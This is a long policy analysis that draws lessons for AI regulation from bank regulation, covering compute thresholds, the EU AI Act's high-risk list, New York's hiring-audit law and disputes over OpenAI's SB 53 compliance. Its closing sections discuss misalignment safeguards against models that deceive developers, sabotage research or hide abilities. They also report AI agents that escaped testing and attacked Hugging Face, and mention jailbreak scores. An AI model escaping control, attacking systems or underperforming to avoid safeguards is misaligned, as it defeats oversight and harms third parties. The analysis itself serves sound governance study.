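A bank close to its most profitable size loses little by being slightly smaller, so a burden of only 0.41% of profits was enough to make some banks give up about 9% of their assets. AI developers near a compute threshold may also lose little by staying below it. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 14% more compute improves a model's predictions by only about 2%. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 with very little loss in performance.

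For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two burdens together came to about $4.16 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Industry surveys gave much higher figures. One by *Bank Director* magazine put the cost of the Act at 9.9% of profits, compared with the 0.52% that Alvero and colleagues inferred from bunching. The researchers suspect that banks exaggerate in surveys to win looser rules. Their own figure depends on a simplified model of how banks choose their size, but it is based on what banks actually gave up to avoid the duties. Legislators have similar reason to be cautious about AI developers' estimates of compliance costs.

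Banks' expenses barely rose after the Act, which alone would have given the opposite impression. But some banks had avoided the duties by shrinking, and some costs, such as holding more capital, do not appear in the accounts as expenses.

After Congress relaxed many of the requirements in 2018, the estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, and at $50 billion it almost disappeared. The data cover only about a year after the change, but they support the view that the requirements had caused the bunching. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees still applied.

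### Shrinking at year-end

A bank can also drop below a threshold just for the day that regulators measure it. Regulators use year-end data to score the world's largest banks on 13 indicators of their importance to the global financial system. They sort the scores into bands, and moving up a band raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are).

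Activity in financial markets falls sharply at year-end, but this alone is weak evidence that banks are trying to lower their scores, because customers are on holiday and several other rules also use year-end data. To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks whose scores were close to the edge of a band, which had the most to gain from a small reduction, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly before the scoring system took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their derivatives contracts at year-end by significantly more than the others did.

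The scoring system accounted for a year-end fall of about €30 trillion in the face value of these derivatives, or 5% of the global total. This was around half of the total year-end fall, even though derivatives make up less than 7% of a bank's score. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term secured lending, was weaker.

Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that the most important banks cut certain exposures at year-end and rebuilt them at the start of the new year, in both cases about twice as strongly as other banks.

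This behaviour changed which banks regulators classified as important. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of EU banks by Garcia and others, which estimated that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because they shrank at year-end. Three of them avoided the classification entirely. Naylor (2024) adds that a few banks can distort every bank's requirements, because the system scores each bank relative to the others. A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would have the same weakness, since a developer that understated the largest run would lower the threshold for all its competitors.

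The obvious fix is to use an average, so that one quiet day makes little difference. Some evidence suggests this works. Under a separate rule on bank borrowing, EU banks could use their quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to use daily averages. Research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that the EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end much more than the others. In March 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, proposed using averages over the year for most of the 13 indicators.

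Compute thresholds avoid this problem because a developer cannot temporarily reduce the compute it used to train a model. The problem could arise with thresholds based on numbers of users or business customers, if a regulator counted these customers and users on a single known date.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When a firm is growing quickly, an average lags behind its actual size. Suppose a bank's assets at the end of four successive quarters are $70 billion, $85 billion, $105 billion and $125 billion. The bank passed $100 billion in the third quarter, but its four-quarter average is still about $96 billion. If its assets reach $145 billion in the fifth quarter, the average passes $100 billion six months after the bank did.

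Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and it failed the next day. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review blames the bank's managers first, but also finds that the rules and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors were too slow.

The 2018 law had raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks above $100 billion. Supporters of the change had argued that banks below $250 billion posed less risk to the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. The Federal Reserve then wrote a lighter set of rules for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.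 Silicon Valley Bank's four-quarter average passed $100 billion in 2021, but even then long transition periods applied. The Federal Reserve compared the dates with those under the earlier rules:

| Requirement | Earlier rules | Rules after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by supervisors | 2020 | 2024 |
| Parent company's plan for orderly failure | From July 2019 | None |
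| Minimum liquid assets | Full requirement before the bank failed | Reduced requirement from late 2023 |

The bank therefore failed before supervisors had ever stress-tested it. It would also have missed the full liquidity requirement. The Federal Reserve calculated that in December 2022 the bank held about 91% of the liquid assets it would have needed, a shortfall of $8 billion. By the end of February 2023 the shortfall was $14 billion.

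The supervisors' habits added to the delay. About eight people supervised the bank until it joined the large-bank group in 2021, when a new team of 20 took over. The new team inherited good ratings from when the bank was smaller, and some doubted it was reasonable to lower a rating so soon after their colleagues had confirmed it. The first downgrade came in August 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

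It is uncertain whether the earlier rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank might have limited its growth to avoid them, another case of bunching. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* attributes the failure to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions, not to the 2018 law. But the earlier rules would at least have required more tests, several years sooner. The failure also undermined the argument for the higher threshold, because the government had to guarantee uninsured deposits for fear that the panic would spread to other banks.

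The US state laws on frontier AI contain a similar delay. Their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2027 to $4 billion in 2028 does not become a large developer until January 2029. A law could instead use the higher of last year's revenue and four times the latest quarter's revenue. This would cover fast-growing firms sooner without exempting a firm after one weak quarter, but it would also cover some firms that had only had one unusually good quarter.

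### How a bank's own model sets its capital

Silicon Valley Bank also changed how it measured its own risk. When its exposure to interest rates exceeded an internal limit in April 2022, it changed its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This resolved the breach in the model without reducing the actual risk. After failing its own liquidity tests later that year, the bank switched to less conservative assumptions for those too.

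For many large banks, such models also determine how much capital the law requires. Capital is funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. Under the standard approach to corporate loans, a bank usually needs capital equal to 8% of the part of a loan not backed by collateral, however safe the borrower is. This encourages banks to choose riskier borrowers, because they pay higher interest and the bank needs no more capital to lend to them.

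Since 2007, an international agreement called Basel II has let banks use their own models instead, if supervisors approve them. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by regulators converts this into a risk weight:

Required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

If a bank lends €100 million and estimates a 0.38% probability of default, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs €5.19 million in capital. If the correct probability is 0.49%, the risk weight should be about 73% and the capital €5.85 million. The bank gains most from underestimating the risk of its safest borrowers, because the risk weight rises fastest when the probability of default is low.

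The argument for these models resembles the argument for using capability evaluations instead of compute thresholds. Both the models and the evaluations replace a crude measure with one that tracks the danger more closely, but in both cases the firm produces the result itself and is worse off if the result is high.

### German banks and the loans that counted

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks' risk estimates changed when they began to affect capital. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the new approach, moving their loans over in stages as supervisors approved each model. For several years, each of these banks therefore reported estimates both for loans where the estimates determined its capital and for loans where they did not yet matter.

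Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan in each group. Both banks had to estimate the company's probability of default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

The averages for 2008 to 2012 show that the lower estimates were also less accurate:

| | Estimates that set capital | Estimates that did not |
|---|---|---|
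| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The interest rates suggest the banks knew which loans were riskier, although Behn and colleagues could calculate these rates for only a small share of the loans. The error was worst among the loans the banks rated safest. In the quarter with the lowest estimates, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their loans, an increase of 76%.

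Some of the underestimation may be innocent. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business. Its risk estimates will then be too low on average, even if nobody intended to mislead the regulator. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened and do not accuse the banks of fraud. But the interest rates are hard to reconcile with honest optimism, and banks with less capital to spare reported lower estimates for the same companies.

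The banks did not significantly lower their risk estimates for existing loans when those estimates began to count, a change that supervisors could easily have noticed. The underestimates were mostly for new loans. The reform also helped the largest banks grow, because only they could afford to build the models. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the standard approach.

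### US banks rating the same borrowers

In the United States, when several banks share one large loan, each bank that uses internal models, or is preparing to, must report its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than other banks did for the same borrower at the same time. A bank with little capital could estimate the probability of default as much as one percentage point lower than a bank with plenty, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%.

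The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics, so it cannot be explained by some banks always being more optimistic and holding less capital for that reason. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, for which outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans those banks arranged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had.

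Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. The final version of their study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), warns of the "perils of regulation premised on self-reporting".

### Approval, benchmarking and floors

Supervisors had approved every German model before it could affect capital. Each bank had to show that it had used its model internally for at least three years, and had to check the model's accuracy every year after approval. These safeguards did not prevent the underestimates. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, so each review covered too few defaults to prove a consistent error. They also did not see the interest rates that gave researchers an important clue.

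More staff would help with some of this. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved about 100 people and more than 200 on-site examinations. The safety team at the EU's AI Office has about 38 people and a harder subject. Behn and colleagues doubt that extra supervision would solve the underlying problem, because banks would adapt to whatever model the rules used, even one supervisors had written.

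Benchmarking, which compares different banks' estimates for the same borrower, makes an unusually low figure easy to find. The American reporting programme exists partly for this purpose. But benchmarking cannot detect an error that all the banks share. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may start reporting whatever they expect the others to report. The estimates would then agree more closely without being more accurate.

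A 2017 revision of the Basel rules instead limits how much a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement. It raises the minimum probability of default that a bank can enter for a borrower. It also adds an output floor, which keeps the total requirement from falling below a set percentage of what the standard approach requires. Suppose the floor is 70% and a bank has €100 million of unsecured loans, all among those it considers safest. The standard approach requires €8 million. The average model in the German study would have required only €1.9 million, but the floor raises this to €5.6 million. Based on actual default rates, the requirement should have been about €6.1 million.

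A floor works without anyone having to prove that a bank's model is wrong. But a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model estimates gets no benefit from reporting that, which brings back some of the problem that internal models were supposed to solve.

The German data end in 2012, so they cannot show how well the later repairs work, but they offer some indirect support for limiting banks' discretion. Banks that estimated both the probability of default and how much they would lose had lower risk weights but higher losses than banks that estimated only the probability of default and took the other inputs from regulators. This is a comparison of averages, and the data were too weak to confirm it with the more careful methods used elsewhere in the study.

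AI law could set a similar floor. The developer of any model above a compute threshold would have minimum duties, such as incident reporting and outside testing. Evaluations, including the developer's own, could add to those duties but not remove them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Borrowers default often enough for researchers to show that banks underestimated risk. The German study covered about 238,000 observations of loans for which the banks' estimates determined capital requirements, and the researchers could see within a year whether each borrower had defaulted. By contrast, if a developer wrongly concludes that its model cannot significantly help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no sign of the mistake for years. The first sign could be an attack, and investigators might still be unable to tell how much the model had contributed.

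Size is also easier to check in banking. Auditors examine a bank's assets, whereas a compute total comes from the developer's own records. The European Commission's 30% margin of error is wide enough for Larkfield to report a total for Heron below the EU threshold. A bank has to give up business to stay under $10 billion, but Larkfield might only have to choose a favourable estimation method.

Slight bunching of AI models just below a threshold would also be hard to detect because there are so few models. Epoch AI has counted only 33 above 10^25 operations, some of them based on estimated totals.

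Unlike banks, which don't advertise that their borrowers are likely to default, AI developers have an incentive to report high scores because they use them to advertise their models. But this offers little protection against understating the most serious risks, such as help with weapons, because developers don't compete for customers by advertising those capabilities.

Both research designs could still be useful for AI. Following the German study, a regulator could check whether a developer's models do worse on tests that trigger safeguards than on similar tests with no consequences. Based on the American study, several outside evaluators could test the same model separately. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already both test some of Anthropic's models. For their results to work as a benchmark, they would need the same access to the model, and each would have to record its conclusions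 before seeing the other's or the company's.

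## Lists of high-risk uses

A list of high-risk uses classifies a system by what its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it to do, whereas compute thresholds, designation and capability tests classify a model or the firm behind it. The novelty of the technology makes no difference to whether a use is listed, so a ten-year-old tool that scores job applicants and runs on a laptop is still subject to extra duties if scoring applicants is on the list.

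The best-known list, Annex III of the EU's AI Act, names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need independent safety checks.

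### What a list catches and what it misses

In hiring or lending, the greater danger is often a system that does its job badly, whereas capability tests are meant to find models that can do too much. A tool that compares applicants with past employees may mark down women for a job that mostly men have held, and even a tool with very little ability can do this to thousands of people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite a similar risk, that technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results, as a reason for listing systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces.

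A list is also easy to apply early, because a company usually knows what it plans to sell long before it can estimate training compute or run a test.

But Annex III would not cover Heron, Larkfield's hypothetical model, just because it could help an amateur make a pathogen, since no company offers a model for that purpose. Under the Act, even misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee does not count as a system's intended purpose. The rules on systemic-risk models have to cover the pathogen risk instead.

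Very similar systems can also be classified differently. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, but not if jobseekers use it themselves to rank vacancies, because they then control it and no employer sees the result. Yet a biased ranking could steer the same people away from the same jobs in both cases.

### How a provider exempts its own system

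Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system decide that it is not high-risk after all. The provider needs to meet only one of four conditions, and no official has to approve the decision. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission illustrates the conditions with examples like these:

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
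|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new outcome |
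| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains, because there is no separate test of whether the system could cause harm. The Commission therefore wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances or reliability. Simply grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. But a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies would lose its exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics. Many of the most contentious systems in hiring, lending and education exist to evaluate people, so this rule leaves the exemption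 mainly to clerical tools.

Before selling a system under the exemption, a provider must document the system's intended purpose, why it is on the list, which condition applies and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documentation, examine the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

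### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company called Brindle sells a recruitment tool called Sift. Sift scores each application out of 100 against the job description and ranks the applications by score, highest first. An employer receives 400 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 40. Brindle describes this in its brochure as preparing applications for human review, and exempts Sift as a tool that performs a preparatory task.

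Under the draft guidelines, Sift does not qualify for the exemption. Annex III lists analysing and filtering job applications, and Sift stays on the list even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking documents. Sift goes further because it evaluates each applicant, and nobody reads the other 360 applications. It also uses applicants' personal data to judge their suitability. This is profiling, which would rule out the exemption even if scoring were preparatory.

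Brindle might split Sift into one program that extracts information from CVs and another that ranks them. If Brindle had configured the two to work as one system, the Commission would assess them together, so Brindle could not claim an exemption for the extraction program alone.

Brindle could instead remove the scores. The draft guidelines exempt a tool that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. (They call this a narrow procedural task but cite the provision on preparatory tasks, possibly by mistake.) But search results still have to appear in some order, and if Sift sorts them by relevance and the recruiter reads the first 40, the effect is much the same as before.

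The guidelines also treat a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. Brindle's duties could therefore depend on whether a sorted page of search results counts as a shortlist. Brindle makes the initial decision on this question, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU amended these rules through the AI Omnibus, a regulation published on July 24, 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The high-risk rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay because technical standards and other help for companies were late.

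The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under Article 6(3). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this. Their decision matters because an authority needs to know about an exemption before it can ask to see the reasoning behind it.

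The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not automatically bring high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger health or safety.

The Commission is also late with its guidelines. It had planned to publish them in February 2026 but released only a draft, in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

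Under its transitional rules, the Act generally covers a system already on the market before a cut-off date only if the system's design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool that would be high-risk if a company launched it today.

### Purposes, chatbots and agents

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers can therefore influence how their systems are classified, and the Commission tries to limit this. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

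General-purpose systems are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Suppose Larkfield sells an assistant built on Heron for "any office task". The assistant would be high-risk, because office tasks include ranking job applicants. Larkfield would probably then clearly exclude every listed use in all its materials. The assistant would no longer be high-risk, although it could still rank applicants as well as before.

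An employer that used the assistant for hiring anyway could take on the provider's legal duties by changing the system's purpose. This closes the gap in theory, but a manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five is unlikely to know that the company may have just taken on those duties.

AI agents create a similar difficulty. The Commission does not treat them as a separate category, and its draft guidelines assess an agent's linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. This works for an agent sold to recruiters. But if an employer tells a general agent to clear an inbox, the agent might rank the job applications it finds there without being asked. The employer's instruction would not have mentioned a listed use, and the provider's documents might have excluded all listed uses.

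A list also covers only the uses somebody has thought to include. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add to it without a new law, but under Article 7 any new use has to belong to one of the eight existing areas. AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, do not obviously belong to any of them. The Act puts them in a lower-risk category, where the main duty is to tell users they are talking to a machine. If companions needed high-risk duties, legislators would probably have to amend the Act itself.

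### How many systems are hard to classify

While legislators were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft rules. In *AI Act* (2023), it classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

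These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which could have moved some systems out of the high-risk class. The exemption could also have made others harder to classify, as Sift's search results show.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 German start-ups (11%). Start-ups may be easier to classify than large companies' internal systems, so the drop from 40% does not prove that the law became clearer. Of the start-ups it could classify, 25% were high-risk and 48% were low-risk. When the Commission first proposed the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements. A sample of start-ups cannot disprove that estimate, but it suggests that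 the rules may affect new companies more than the estimate implied.

### New York City's hiring law

The EU will have no record of how providers use the Article 6(3) exemption until its rules apply. New York City has regulated one of the same uses, hiring, since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

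In practice, employers decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. The EU's approach is stricter on this point, because a system stays on the list even when a person makes the decision.

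In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was not covered, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law did change some behaviour.

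The search mostly covered employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, and the students would have missed notices sent only to applicants because they did not apply for jobs. Still, even a determined job seeker would have had trouble finding this information.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of 386 published ratios were that low, although auditors said in interviews for a related study that many tools on the market score below 0.8. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which may cost far more than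 the city's fines.

A later and wider search produced similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law does not necessarily cover all such software.

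The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of which never reached the responsible agency.

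The EU's database should remove part of this uncertainty. New York has no central register, whereas researchers in Europe could count the systems that providers had exempted and ask authorities to look into doubtful ones. But providers have to register only if they accept that their system is on the list. Those that deny this outright have nothing to document or register, so their claims will be harder to find than the exemptions.

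### Asking the ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Before a company deploys a system, it must assess whether the system is "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk. The company can also ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to make the assessment, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). If a system is high-impact, the company must be able to explain the system's results, protect users, provide for human supervision and document what it has done.

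Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that, under the draft rules, the ministry would answer within 30 days, based on the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible effect on fundamental rights. If Brindle sold Sift in South Korea, it could describe how the search results are sorted and get an official answer before launch. In the EU, it could ask the Commission's service desk or a national authority, but it would remain responsible for the classification.

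However, companies do not have to ask the ministry, and a company that benefits from the uncertainty has a good reason not to. If the ministry says the system is high-impact, the company can no longer plausibly claim to have been unsure. The ministry's answer also depends on how fully the company describes its product. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about the draft rules, including the process for deciding which systems are high-impact.

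The ministry could make the procedure more useful by publishing its answers with trade secrets removed. Companies with similar tools could then use an answer about Sift as guidance, even if they had chosen not to ask.

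## Developers' own declarations

A provider that uses the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption must at least register the system, but developers of the most advanced models have sometimes classified them with a single sentence in a launch document. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no state law attached duties to the term "frontier model", so developers could use it as they liked.

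### Two models that OpenAI called "not frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. The first version of its system card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted the sentence hours later, for reasons that Fortune (2025) called unclear. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a commentary on the launch, remarked that someone at the company had evidently felt the need to include the sentence.

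OpenAI had given reasons for the label. In the passage that The Verge quoted, the company said GPT-4.5 was its largest language model but added no new frontier capabilities. The model also did worse than earlier reasoning models, such as o1, on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities.

Saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model was defensible if "frontier" refers to what a model can do, but if it refers to training compute, a company's largest model is the most likely to qualify. A developer that chooses its own definition can pick one that excludes its model. The choice had little effect here because OpenAI published its risk ratings anyway. The *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

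The label mattered more for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched that April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an extract on AllSides (2025). Yet OpenAI advertised it as better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming.

VentureBeat later reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 at resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind GPT-4o-mini and o3. These scores do not show that the model was dangerous, but a customer choosing a model on launch day would have wanted them. OpenAI gave its label as the reason for not publishing a card.

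SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so under that statute the same label would be a claim about how much compute was used to train the model. That is an improvement, but an outsider still could not check the claim unless the developer published the total.

### What SB 53 adds to a developer's word

A developer decides for itself whether SB 53 covers it. If it accepts that it is a large frontier developer, it must follow the framework it publishes. It also may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so anyone else who suspects a breach can only complain.

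Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that when companies write their safety frameworks, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". He added that they then have to follow through (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework has few commitments that a company could clearly break.

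### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations. In one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough for a High rating, but could not rule out that it was.

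Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it.

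OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also acknowledged in the card that it monitored internal use after the fact, which did not give the protection that a formal safeguards report would need.

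Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed. OpenAI can fairly say that it knows what it meant, but a published commitment is of little use if its author can decide what it means after a model has triggered it.

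Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The evidence in its card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it solved none.

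OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same document. For cybersecurity, it assumed a dangerous ability was present because it could not rule one out, but for autonomy it accepted the lack of a demonstrated ability as enough reason not to add the safeguards, even though its test was weaker. Under the cybersecurity standard, it would probably have had to add them.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's later reports on OpenAI's compliance mention no penalty or ruling, so the complaint remains an allegation. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had rated the model High as a precaution. If the state punished a company in that position, other developers might be slower to declare a danger they could not prove.

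### Later complaints and the state's lawsuit

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. In its new Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

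This complaint depends less on interpretation, because a reader can see that a tier is missing. OpenAI answered that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under that framework. But the framework has no category for loss of control, so the older ratings cannot fully replace the missing ones.

After OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, according to Fortune (2026). The February dispute involved different models, and nobody has shown that the safeguards at issue then would have prevented the attack.

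California opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state announced a lawsuit on November 15 in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

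The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. According to OpenAI's account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and nobody instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A court has yet to decide between these accounts, but the case shows that a developer's assurances can have legal consequences under ordinary consumer law, whether or not anyone has classified the model.

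### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic declared a model too dangerous for general release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to partners in a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

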